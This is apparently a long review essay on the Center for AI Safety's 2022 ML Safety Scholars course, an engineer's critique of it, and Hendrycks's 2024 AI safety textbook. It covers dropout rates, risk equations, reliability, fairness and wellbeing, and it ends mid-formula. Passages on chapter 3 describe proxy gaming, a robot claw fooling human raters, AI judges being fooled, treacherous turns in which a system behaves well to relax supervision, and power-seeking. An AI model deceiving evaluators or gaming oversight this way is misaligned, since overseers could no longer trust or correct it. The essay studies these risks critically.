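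Woodside reported that 90% of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar. Only about six graduates had no previous contact with either. CAIS had advertised the course mainly on effective altruism and AI safety forums and through student groups. The students' prior interest could have distorted the results in either direction, because they were probably more receptive to the arguments but had less room to become more concerned. The trial therefore provides little evidence about ML researchers who were not already open to the idea of existential risk, the audience the course's creators most wanted to reach.

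There is less evidence of what students learned. Most did well on a final exam, but the report doesn't include their scores. Among graduates, neither an earlier online ML course nor advanced mathematics significantly predicted grades. That is mildly encouraging for beginners, but students could resubmit failed assignments, and many of those who struggled most had presumably left.

### Lost time, dropouts and plagiarism

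Deep learning took up time meant for safety. Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on the ML Safety course instead of the planned three. The plan was already tight, with all of monitoring and alignment in week seven. Late deadlines made this worse. Each week's work was due a week after it ended, so students put it off, and many didn't start the week-five lectures until week six. Woodside recommended dropping the general ML section, which students found less useful, and giving more time to both deep learning and safety.

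Many applicants had also assumed the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Of the 41 who left, 13 cited personal, family or health reasons and 12 wanted to spend their time on other things. Others found the work harder or longer than they had expected.

Woodside's percentages imply that roughly 60% of the women dropped out (about 30 started and about 12 graduated), compared with about 30% of the other students. In a regression that controlled for other factors, women's odds of leaving were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more usual 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 18, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Staff also guessed students' genders for this analysis, because the dropouts had never reported theirs.

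Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since 13% of women and 11% of men left because the content was harder or took longer than expected. Personal, family and health reasons accounted for 20% of women and 9% of men, and plagiarism for 17% and 5%, though 17% of the women is only about five people. Woodside regretted not offering extensions more actively and not following up with students who fell behind, especially women.

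Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism. At least two appeared to have enrolled for the stipend with no intention of doing the work, and CAIS expelled them. Most cases were probably less deliberate. Struggling students plagiarized more, the early rules on extensions were strict, and one student didn't seem to know what counted as plagiarism in a programming assignment. Woodside found no significant relationship between cheating and a background in effective altruism, despite having assumed that people involved in the movement wouldn't cheat.

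Woodside also wished that the program had included more counterarguments to AI risk, and suggested adding those of the researcher Katja Grace. Students did pick out the strongest and weakest criticisms of each research area, and they debated claims such as that deep learning cannot seek power because it is only matrix multiplication. But most of the criticisms came from *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post in which Woodside and Hendrycks argued for the research areas that the course teaches. None of the main readings argued at length that an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

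### CAIS's own estimate of the program's value

CAIS didn't repeat the program, but that fall it ran an abridged version for students who already knew deep learning, described in *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*. In July 2023 it published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which models what such programs achieve for their cost. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

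| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

ML Safety Scholars did badly mainly because CAIS expected it to have relatively little effect on what its students would later work on. That is plausible, since nine out of ten already had some contact with the movement or the field, and many might have gone into safety research anyway.

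The figures are very rough. Most of the assumptions came from "a short moment of thought" and were then adjusted to make them consistent. CAIS's estimate for ML Safety Scholars fell from 340 research years to 6.4 once it allowed for changes in productivity, people leaving AI research and the lower value of later work, which it discounted by 20% a year. The same allowances cut the other programs' estimates heavily too, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the totals. One commenter asked which inputs came from evidence such as student surveys and which from CAIS's own opinions, and the post doesn't make this clear.

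### An engineer's review

The most detailed public criticism of the course itself is *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written a month after the August 2022 launch. Its author, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in ML, had watched the lectures and looked through the review questions. The text includes Woodside's replies. Other write-ups mainly explain the material, such as *My attempt at trying to summarize Intro to ML*, a student's 30-page summary.

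The engineer liked the course's use of established safety engineering, especially the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers of protection together stop most accidents. But he or she complained that the lectures introduced some engineering ideas and then made little use of them. One example was STAMP, a method that treats safety as a property of a whole system instead of looking for a single chain of causes. The complaint seems fair for the lectures, but the Scholars had more practice because they watched a separate talk on STAMP and compared the two ways of explaining a problem, such as malaria or their own procrastination.

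The engineer also questioned a bow tie diagram, which places an accident in the middle, measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. The lecture put monitoring on the right. The engineer pointed out that an alarm that detects a wet floor can stop someone from slipping but doesn't soften the fall. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could take an AI system out of use in a dangerous situation. That is a good defense of monitoring, but taking the system out of use still sounds more like preventing an accident than limiting the damage.

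### Do the four categories overlap?

The engineer's broadest complaint in the review was that robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety were "rather fuzzy" categories. The engineer asked why a model isn't aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to the real world.

Under the definitions in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, a model can be robust and still misaligned if its developers trained it toward a bad goal, which it then pursues reliably in every setting.

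A case from the review is harder to classify. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This was both a robustness failure, because it appeared only under new conditions, and an alignment failure, because the mouse was competently pursuing the wrong goal. A commenter on the review said the course should distinguish between abilities that carry over to new conditions and goals that do. The course's creators added a paper on this kind of failure after another commenter suggested it, but put it under monitoring, with the readings on emergent behavior.

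The complaint is partly right. Overlapping categories matter more for the risk equation, where each research area is supposed to reduce a different term, than for a list of lectures. They are not a serious problem in the lectures, since a student can learn about the mouse under any heading.

### How would a catastrophe happen?

The engineer wanted a step-by-step account of how current ML systems could lead to an existential catastrophe and how the course's methods would help prevent it. The overview lecture seemed to rely on brief arguments and the opinions of famous people. Weaponized AI was the most concrete danger in the course, and the engineer found it harder to see how deceptive or persuasive AI could cause a catastrophe.

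The launch announcement lists six dangers in the syllabus. The complaint is that the course didn't cover them in enough depth, and Woodside replied that the section was unfinished. The Scholars' readings, such as Carlsmith's report, filled some of the gap, but someone who only watched the lectures would have missed them.

One commenter defended the brevity, arguing that the course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical work, and that too much about catastrophe might drive the second group away. Hendrycks and Woodside had given a similar reason for leaving a full discussion of existential risk out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, saying that many academic readers would not have been receptive to it. The engineer answered that it might be better to remove the existential risk lecture than to quote famous people without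 properly examining the arguments. This is a strong point, because the course asks students to judge those arguments for themselves.

The later lecture on natural selection came closer to what the engineer wanted. Hendrycks (2024) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution by natural selection produces selfish behavior, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish and erode human control. Because the argument is laid out in steps, students can see where to disagree. The second step is the most doubtful, because developers choose which models to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and could select for obedience. The argument holds only if competition is strong enough to override those choices.

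### Would the methods work on stronger systems?

Many of the techniques seemed to the engineer to be specific to image classifiers, and he or she doubted that training on rotated photos would help anyone align a far more capable system. Woodside agreed about the rotated photos but said such work could show what robustness in general requires. The course also relied less on images than the review suggests. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, the same engineer's notes, mentions robustness tests for language models, a test of whether they repeat common falsehoods, and agents that play text adventure games.

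The doubt about anomaly detection is harder to answer. For a very general system, it may not be clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of unfamiliar examples can also catch kinds it has never seen. This helps only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can still be meaningfully distinguished. EleutherAI's later experiment with the names Alice and Bob shows that anomaly detection can work on language models, though the researchers had created the two behaviors themselves.

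The engineer also suspected that some safety methods simply improved models' general capabilities, which the course itself advised against. Woodside replied convincingly that adversarially robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, but he conceded that anomaly detection was somewhat more closely tied to general ability. The engineer also thought calibration made models more powerful by improving their forecasts. This objection is partly right, because temperature scaling, a calibration method, makes a classifier's forecasts more useful but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

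The engineer thought several topics were only loosely related to safety. Machine ethics seemed like complicated pattern recognition, and cyberdefense seemed to concern criminals more than misaligned AI. Woodside replied that cyberdefense matters because a responsible developer's models could be stolen and then used recklessly. Machine ethics may also have a practical use. In text adventure games described in the engineer's own notes, an "artificial conscience" steered agents toward moral behavior without lowering their performance. The engineer did not object to the absence of fairness or privacy, and wanted a clearer focus on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would have taken the course further from AI ethics as most universities taught it.

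## The 2024 textbook: its plan and its safety chapters

The 2024 textbook covers many of the topics in the 2022 ML Safety course, which required students to know deep learning, but it is written for people who may never have studied AI or philosophy. Readers can pick the chapters they need and skip the few formulas.

Hendrycks builds the book around general frameworks from engineering, economics, biology and other fields, mainly for two reasons. Most people already reason about AI risk with some model in mind but rarely spell it out, and Hendrycks wants to replace these unstated models with explicit ones that have proved reliable over time. The frameworks also apply equally well to a person, a company, a country or an AI system, so they should stay useful as the technology changes. This approach is sensible, given how quickly some of the 2022 course's experiments dated. But it gives students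 less hands-on practice than the earlier course, in which they attacked and inspected real models. The book's website offers videos, slides, quizzes and discussion questions instead.

### Publication and plan

The Center for AI Safety put the textbook online for free in 2024. Its post *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced the book and an accompanying online course, and listed a print edition as forthcoming. CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, published that edition with a 2025 copyright date and recommends it for advanced undergraduate and graduate courses.

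The published edition is also free to download, under a Creative Commons license (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0). Anyone may share the book for noncommercial purposes with credit, but distributing a translated or otherwise altered version requires permission. The license doesn't cover most third-party material in the book. Hendrycks adds seven appendices online, on subjects such as normative ethics and reinforcement learning.

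| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks; 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety; 4. Safety Engineering; 5. Complex Systems |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics; 7. Collective Action Problems; 8. Governance |

The textbook begins with catastrophic risks, whereas the 2022 course left its full argument about existential risk until the end, partly to avoid putting off ML researchers. Chapter 2 explains machine learning with little mathematics, for readers who need that background before the safety chapters.

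### Four sources of catastrophe

Chapter 1 is an informal survey, with scenarios, of four ways that AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Source | Kind of cause | Example | Closest later chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to help create a pathogen | 8. Governance |
| AI race | Structural | Companies or armies deploy unsafe systems to keep up with rivals | 7. Collective Action Problems |
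| Organizational risks | Accidental | A developer with poor safety habits loses track of a complex system | 4. Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend | 3. Single-Agent Safety |

Hendrycks describes the match with later chapters as loose and imperfect. Chapter 3, for example, also deals with malicious use. It covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge, such as parts of virology, from a model.

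One disaster can also have several sources. In a scenario from chapter 4, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, a powerful model leaks, and someone uses it to release a deadly pathogen. The four sources are useful as a list of places to intervene, but adding up the probability of disaster from each would count this one three times.

### From rat tails to treacherous turns

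Chapter 3 keeps the 2022 course's four areas but puts monitoring first and moves many topics. Proxy gaming and Trojans move from monitoring to robustness. Anomaly detection, which had its own lecture and assignment in the course, gets little more than a paragraph. The alignment material focuses on deception and power-seeking, while machine ethics moves to chapter 6 and cooperation to chapter 7. The systemic safety material adds defenses against pandemics and misinformation. The examples include many more language models.

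Four topics end with a section labeled "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extremely damaging outcome. These sections cover AI systems that develop their own goals, AI systems that fool other AI systems meant to evaluate them, treacherous turns, and the pursuit of power. The chapter usually introduces each risk with a smaller failure that has already happened.

An example of proxy gaming comes from Hanoi, where in 1902 the French colonial government paid a bounty for every rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. People bred rats for their tails, or cut off the tails and let the rats go. The number of tails was a proxy for having fewer rats, and it became a worse one as people tried harder to earn the bounty. Hendrycks calls this effort "optimization pressure" and argues that more capable AI systems will apply more of it.

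Another example connects the subject with fairness. A 2019 study examined a US healthcare algorithm that had assessed 200 million people, using past spending as a proxy for health. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were, and they received about half as much care as equally sick patients from other groups. The spending data was a bad proxy from the start, so this isn't really a case of gaming, where an algorithm finds a loophole. Still, a student who understands why the proxy failed learns something about both discrimination and alignment.

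In the next step, the judges are human. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by having people watch video clips and choose the better attempt. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it were grasping the ball. More cameras would have exposed this, but people can't watch everything, and developers may increasingly use AI systems as judges instead. Those systems can be fooled too, because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If AI systems also help build their successors, a fooled judge could approve an unsafe one.

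In the last step, the treacherous turn, the system seeks a high score only to get people to relax their supervision, so that it can then pursue a hidden goal. Hendrycks points out that a system with only short-term goals would have little reason to wait.

Good evidence supports the early steps, but the last step needs several further assumptions. The chapter compares that step to Volkswagen's emissions cheating, in which cars detected tests and ran more cleanly during them. The case shows how a test can fail when its subject recognizes it. But Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception, so it doesn't show that an AI system would develop a hidden goal by itself.

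Hendrycks makes a more cautious claim about power-seeking than the argument associated with Bostrom, which holds that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to acquire resources. If power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is useful by definition, but that doesn't show that it is worth seeking. A robot sent to buy milk would finish sooner by going to the store than by first becoming a billionaire, and an agent that grabs power may provoke others to stop it.

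The chapter then borrows from structural realism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power because no higher authority protects them. AI agents outside anyone's control might be in a similar position. The comparison is useful for finding conditions that would make power-seeking more likely, but realists disagree about how much power states should seek. Kenneth Waltz argued that a bid for dominance is usually unwise because other states will punish it, while John Mearsheimer considered it sensible to gain as much power as possible. The comparison is also imperfect because developers can retrain a model, an option states don't have with their rivals.

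### Nines of reliability

Chapter 4 opens with a warning against copying safety measures from aircraft or nuclear weapons, because each technology has its own risks. Hendrycks recommends using the general ideas of safety engineering instead. Alongside the disaster risk equation, the chapter introduces "nines of reliability". If *p* is the chance that a system gets a decision right, its number of nines is

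k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A self-driving car that gets 99.9% of its decisions right has −log₁₀(0.001) = 3 nines. If it makes 1,000 decisions an hour, it makes about one mistake an hour. With four nines it makes about one every 10 hours, and with five, about one every 100 hours. These differences are hard to see in percentages. An improvement from 50% to 75% looks large but only halves the number of mistakes, while one from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts them by nine-tenths.

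The nines measure how often a system fails, not how much harm its failures do, so three nines may be plenty for a chess program but far too few for a car.

Hendrycks also thinks that safety researchers should try to make catastrophic risk negligible instead of trying to eliminate it. He suggests aiming for a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century, which means a chance of avoiding one above 99.99%, or four nines. At a constant risk of 0.01% per century, the expected wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 centuries, or a million years. A fifth nine would cut the risk to 0.001% and lengthen the expected wait to ten million years.

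The measure works best when engineers can count failures. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 decisions, they need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody can run such a test for human extinction, so in that case the nines describe a goal with no direct way to check it.

### Swiss cheese and its limits

The chapter lists eight principles for designing safe systems. One is the fail-safe, such as elevator brakes that clamp shut if the cable loses tension. Another is least privilege, which means giving an AI system only the access it needs for its task. The principles can conflict with safety. "Antifragile" systems improve after setbacks, but a system that keeps learning can also learn the wrong things. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because it had learned from Twitter users to post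 racist and sexist remarks.

Defense in depth, another of the principles, is the idea behind the Swiss cheese model from the 2022 course. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Hendrycks suggests three layers for AI: training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and having other AI systems watch for misbehavior. Each might stop about 90% of the problems that reach it. Of 1,000 problems, 100 would get past the first layer, 10 past the second and 1 past the third, so each layer adds one nine of reliability.

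This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 problems involve a trick that gets past all three layers, perhaps because the developer built them from the same model. Each layer could still stop 90% of problems when tested alone, but about 20 would get through instead of 1, and the system would have about 1.7 nines instead of 3. The three layers also protect against somewhat different things. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against a harmful plan that nobody requested.

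The chapter also returns to the bow tie diagram. The engineer who reviewed the 2022 course thought the diagram should group monitoring with prevention rather than with limiting the damage. In the textbook's example, the event in the middle is an AI system starting to game its proxy. An anomaly detector that catches this early limits the damage, so the diagram's placement of monitoring makes more sense here.

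Hendrycks acknowledges that safety engineers largely consider both models too simple and outdated, because the models treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human mistake. The 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander doesn't fit that pattern, because every part worked as designed. When the lander's legs unfolded for landing, sensors registered the movement as touchdown, and the software turned off the thrusters too early.

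Feedback loops cause similar trouble. A program that ranks advertisements by clicks may keep an irrelevant one at the top because its position alone gets it clicks. In other cases, the underlying conditions matter more than any single event. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, a larger room will help more than asking the clumsiest guests to be careful.

The Swiss cheese model is still useful for thinking about a harmful request that has to pass several known checks, but it is much less useful for failures that arise from how the checks interact.

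### Are some accidents inevitable?

For complex systems, the chapter presents theories about whole organizations, two of which conflict. Normal accident theory, from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Extra safety features can increase the risk by adding complexity. For example, two backup monitors may give an operator contradictory instructions.

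The opposing theory points to "high reliability organizations", such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which have low accident rates despite the dangers. They study near misses, resist simple explanations, watch their operations closely, practice for surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision.

Evidence from these organizations doesn't settle the dispute. Several have had near misses, which could mean either that their precautions worked or that they were lucky. Critics also argue that some of them, such as air traffic control, aren't tightly coupled, because controllers leave extra time between landings.

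The comparison with AI developers is even weaker. Nuclear plant staff almost completely understand technical processes that have changed little in decades, while AI developers work with models that they don't fully understand and often replace. An airline also needs a good safety record to stay in business, whereas an AI company may gain from moving faster. Hendrycks raises these objections in general terms, but only after claiming too confidently that AI systems built on these principles would be highly reliable. An AI company could still easily copy the habits of reporting near misses and letting junior staff raise an alarm without settling the theoretical question.

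Other models in the chapter treat safety as a control problem. In STAMP, which the 2022 course also taught, each level of an organization sets limits on the level below, and analysts look for ways those limits weaken over time. "Drift into failure" describes how many small decisions, each harmless by itself, can together make a system dangerous. The chapter explains STAMP much more fully than the engineer found in the lectures, but it doesn't work through an example at an AI company.

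Hendrycks uses drift to connect present harms with catastrophic risk. Disinformation, inequality and job losses to automation are not usually existential threats, but they could become extreme or make other dangers worse, so nobody can neatly separate the risks that matter for human survival from those that don't. This is a good reason to teach the two together, but a student would still need evidence about particular cases to decide which present harms are most likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

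### Tail events

The last part of chapter 4 explains why rare events are hard to plan for. If 999 accidents cost $4 each and one costs $10,000, the average cost is about $14, but the median is $4. Someone who had seen only the $4 accidents would badly underestimate the average.

Human height has "thin tails". Nobody is 100 meters tall, and the average settles after a modest number of measurements. Wealth has "long tails", so one billionaire can change the average of a large sample. Music revenue also has long tails, with the most successful 1% of artists earning about 77% of it.

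With long tails, a small error in a probability can reverse a decision. Hendrycks imagines a lottery in which a player wins $15 in 99.9% of draws and loses $10,000 in the rest. The expected result is a gain:

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.99

If the chance of losing is really 0.3%, it becomes a loss:

0.997 × $15 − 0.003 × $10,000 = −$15.05

The break-even point is a loss probability of about 0.15%, so a player who can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% doesn't know whether to buy a ticket.

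Black swans are tail events that most people didn't see coming. COVID-19 was one by this definition, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. Hendrycks expects AI to be prone to black swans because it is new, complex and increasingly connected to everything else. He argues against waiting for more evidence before acting, because years of ordinary observations reveal little about the worst case. For example, governments that put off buying protective equipment faced a shortage when the pandemic came.

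The pandemic comparison works well for fairly cheap precautions such as stockpiles. It is less helpful for precautions with major drawbacks, such as delaying a useful technology, because benefits can have long tails too, and the chapter's examples of tail events include the internet. If nobody can estimate either tail, the argument supports some caution but not a specific amount.

It is also hard to tell afterward who was right. Successful precautions look unnecessary because the disaster never happens, which is known as the "preparedness paradox". But a decade without a disaster would look the same if there had never been any danger.

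The chapter begins with a risk equation and a numerical target for existential risk, but ends by doubting that anyone can estimate such risks precisely. The 2025 proposal to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI is more optimistic about quantifying risk. A reasonable compromise is to use the equation to find precautions but distrust any total it produces.

### Lessons from complex systems

Chapter 5 defines a complex system as one whose many connected parts produce behavior that nobody could, in practice, work out by studying the parts separately. An ant colony is an example. A hundred army ants on the ground will walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands hunt together and build bridges out of their own bodies. A bicycle isn't a complex system, because each part acts on the next in a predictable way.

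Hendrycks argues that neural networks, the companies that build them and the societies that use them are all complex systems, and draws several lessons for safety. Larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack, so a method that controls a small model may fail on a large one. Neural networks also spread most tasks over many neurons, which makes it hard to understand a model one neuron at a time. And if AI systems make decisions faster than people can follow, people may need more AI systems to supervise them and fix their mistakes. This feedback loop could be hard to reverse.

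Feedback can also make the future hard to predict. The chapter illustrates this with an equation for an animal population, where *x* is the population as a share of the largest that its environment can support and *r* is its growth rate:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With *r* = 3.2, populations that start at 30% and 31% both end up alternating between about 51% and 80%. With *r* = 3.8, they soon separate, reaching 34% and 26% after four generations and 18% and 79% after eight. No realistic survey of the animals would be accurate enough for a long-range forecast.

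The equation shows that simple feedback can produce chaos, but not that AI development is chaotic, and the chapter contains evidence that parts of it are quite regular. A language model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and parameters, even though particular abilities may appear suddenly. Similarly, nobody can forecast the exact temperature on a given day next January, but in the northern hemisphere it will almost certainly be colder than in June.

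A system can also seem complex only because we don't understand it yet. Superconductivity, in which a very cold material carries electricity without resistance, seemed hopelessly complex until physicists explained it through pairs of electrons. Better tools might help researchers explain some of what happens inside neural networks, which may not always be as hard to understand as they are today.

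The most practical lesson is that attempts to fix problems in a complex system often have side effects. Hendrycks therefore suggests that broad measures, such as regulation and a better safety culture, may reduce risk more than narrow technical ones. That may be true, but broad measures affect more parts of the system and so can go wrong in more ways. Trying them on a small scale first would help, although, as with AI models, what works on a small scale may not work on a large one.

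## The 2024 textbook: ethics, society and the harms it omits

The textbook's safety chapters cover how to keep AI systems from doing things that nobody wants, while chapter 6 covers what people should want from them. Hendrycks lists seven goals that sound reasonable, including that AI should do what its users say, do what is fair, follow a democratic process and make people happy. These goals conflict, for example when a user asks for something unfair or a majority votes for something that makes people miserable.

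Hendrycks goes through the main candidates and finds problems with all of them. The chapter covers far more of ethics, including fairness, than the 2022 course did.

### Why the law is not enough

One proposal is to make AI systems obey the law. In a democracy, citizens have some say over the law, while ethics has no such procedure for settling disagreements. Generations of legislators and judges have also tested the law against real disputes.

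Another advantage is that the law combines rules with standards. A rule, such as a fine for driving faster than 70 miles an hour, is easy to apply, but it punishes a driver who speeds up to avoid hitting a pedestrian and lets off one who takes a blind turn at 70. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable" driving, can get both cases right but depends more on the judge. AI systems may need both rules that are hard to misread, such as a requirement to watermark every generated image, and standards that are hard to get around, like Britain's ban on "abusive" tax arrangements.

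But the law leaves a lot out. In the US, people often have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy. Many would help anyway, but an AI system that only followed the law would have no reason to. Laws can also be immoral, as those permitting slavery were. And some crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, concepts that may not make sense for a machine. Hendrycks concludes that AI should follow the law at a minimum, and ethics as well.

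Treating the law as a minimum deals better with gaps in the law than with immoral laws. A system that did so would have helped return escaped slaves to their owners wherever the law required it. To avoid that, it would need permission to disobey some laws, and the chapter doesn't explain who would decide which ones.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

The section on fairness starts with the COMPAS case and then explains how bias gets into a system. Amazon trained a model to screen résumés using its past hiring decisions, in an industry where most employees were men, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. Deleting gender from the data often doesn't help, because other details reveal it. One program for matching donated organs to patients disadvantaged women even though it didn't use their sex, because body size and a blood measurement indicated it.

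Hendrycks defines three measures of fairness:

- **Statistical parity:** each group gets positive decisions at the same rate.
- **Equalized odds:** each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
- **Calibration:** a predicted risk matches how often the event really happens, whichever group a person belongs to.

The earlier loan example showed the drawback of statistical parity. The argument over COMPAS was about the other two measures. ProPublica complained about false positives, and the program's creators replied that its scores were calibrated. Both can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program labels 100 people in each of two groups, and that half of group A reoffends but only 30% of group B does.

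| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labeled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Labeled low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The program is calibrated, since people labeled high-risk have a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get that label.

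Now suppose a different program has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. In group A, it labels 50 people high risk (40 who will reoffend and 10 who won't), so the label is right 80% of the time. In group B, it labels 38 people high risk (24 and 14), so the label is right only 63% of the time. A judge who treats everyone with the label alike will be too harsh on group B compared with group A.

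Hendrycks cites a theorem that no classifier can satisfy all three measures unless the groups have the same base rate or its predictions are perfect. Even perfect predictions wouldn't guarantee statistical parity, because a perfect classifier would label 50% of group A and 30% of group B as high risk.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and engineers can do so without realizing it when they adopt a technical method. In one method that Hendrycks describes as promising, engineers train a second model to predict a person's race from the first model's output, and they penalize the first model whenever the prediction is right. If the output contains no information about race, every group must get the same mix of scores, which is statistical parity. An engineer who uses this method to "remove bias" has chosen statistical parity as the definition of fairness.

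Hendrycks also recommends less technical measures, such as independent audits, gradual deployment and involving affected people in the design. These make it more likely that someone will notice the choice and have to defend it, though the theorem still applies. He adds that people can be badly biased too, so a carefully supervised program may sometimes be fairer than the people it replaces.

### Markets, risk and inequality

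The longest part of chapter 6, about 15 pages, is about whether market forces should decide what AI does. Under ideal conditions, a free market reaches a result in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. These conditions include good information for everyone, no company large enough to set prices and no side effects on outsiders. AI could weaken all of them. For example, training a large model costs a lot but serving one more customer costs little, which favors a few big companies.

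Even a market that works well can have results that many people would find unfair. Suppose a reader would pay up to $20 for a book, the seller would accept $10, and the price is $15. Each side gains $5. If AI lets the seller work out the reader's limit and charge $20, the seller gets the whole $10 gain, but an economist who looked only at the total would see no change.

The discussion of "moral hazard", in which one party takes a risk and others bear the harm, connects ordinary economics with catastrophe. Hendrycks imagines a company with an invention that would make each employee a thousand times richer, but with a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills huge numbers of people. The company can't lose more than everything it owns. If it is worth $10 billion and the accident would do $100 trillion of damage (my figures), the expected damage is 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion, while the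 company's expected loss is only 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million. Legal liability wouldn't close this gap, because the company couldn't pay for the damage. This is a good argument for rules that apply before an accident.

On inequality, Hendrycks cites RAND Corporation estimates that the median US adult with an income received $26,000 in 1975 and $36,000 in 2018, in 2018 dollars. The 2018 figure would have been $57,000 if inequality had stayed the same. AI could widen the gap if it replaces workers instead of making them more productive, because the gains would then go mainly to its owners. He also presents charts in which more unequal countries tend to have more homicides and more political instability. The charts don't show that inequality is the cause, since weak institutions could produce all three.

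The chapter makes a stronger case against using gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for AI. GDP is a proxy, like the rat tails in Hanoi. It leaves out parents' unpaid work and most of the value of Wikipedia, and an AI system told to maximize it might promote overwork.

### What counts as a good life

If neither law nor profit is a good enough goal, AI could aim directly at wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, and Hendrycks uses chatbots to show why the disagreement matters. If wellbeing is pleasure, a chatbot should entertain people. If it is getting what one prefers, the chatbot should give people more of whatever they choose. That could go badly wrong, since a chatbot might act distant after being friendly so that the user keeps coming back for its approval. If wellbeing consists of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, the chatbot should encourage people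 to learn and finish their projects even if they would rather do something else, an idea critics find condescending.

Each way of identifying people's preferences has problems. Their choices can reflect addiction or bad information, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights another cigarette. Their stated preferences are often a better guide, and developers already train models on people's rankings of different answers. But people may rank a true answer lower because it is unwelcome. A third option is to work out what people would want if they were fully informed. Hendrycks gives the example of a country music fan whose "ideal" preference is opera, but who is miserable listening to it.

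Researchers have also trained models to estimate wellbeing directly. In a trolley problem where pulling a lever makes a train hit one person instead of three, one model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and doing nothing at −7.9. Hendrycks suggests using such scores as an "artificial conscience" that penalizes harmful actions. Suppose a plan would earn an agent 10 points of reward but has a wellbeing score of −6. If the designer subtracts 20 points from any plan that scores below −4, the plan's reward falls to −10, and the agent will prefer a harmless plan with a reward of 7.

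The safeguard is only as reliable as the model's scores. The model learned from people's ratings of how pleasant different scenarios were, so it may give a good score to something harmful that sounds pleasant.

### Adding up different people's wellbeing

A decision that affects many people also needs a way to combine their interests. In the textbook's example, a city chooses between three projects, and an AI system predicts how well off each of three residents would be under each project. I added the last column, which shows the product of the three scores.

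| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 192 |
| Education program | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 240 |
| Green park | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 210 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest total, picks the park. The "maximin" rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is based only on the score of whoever is worst off, so it favors the education program. (A later passage in the chapter misstates the scores and gives the clinic as this rule's choice.) "Prioritarian" rules fall between these extremes, counting everyone's gains but giving more weight to those of people who have less. One such rule adds the logarithms of the scores, which ranks the projects in the same order as multiplying the scores, so it also favors the education program.

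A single formula covers all of these rules:

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

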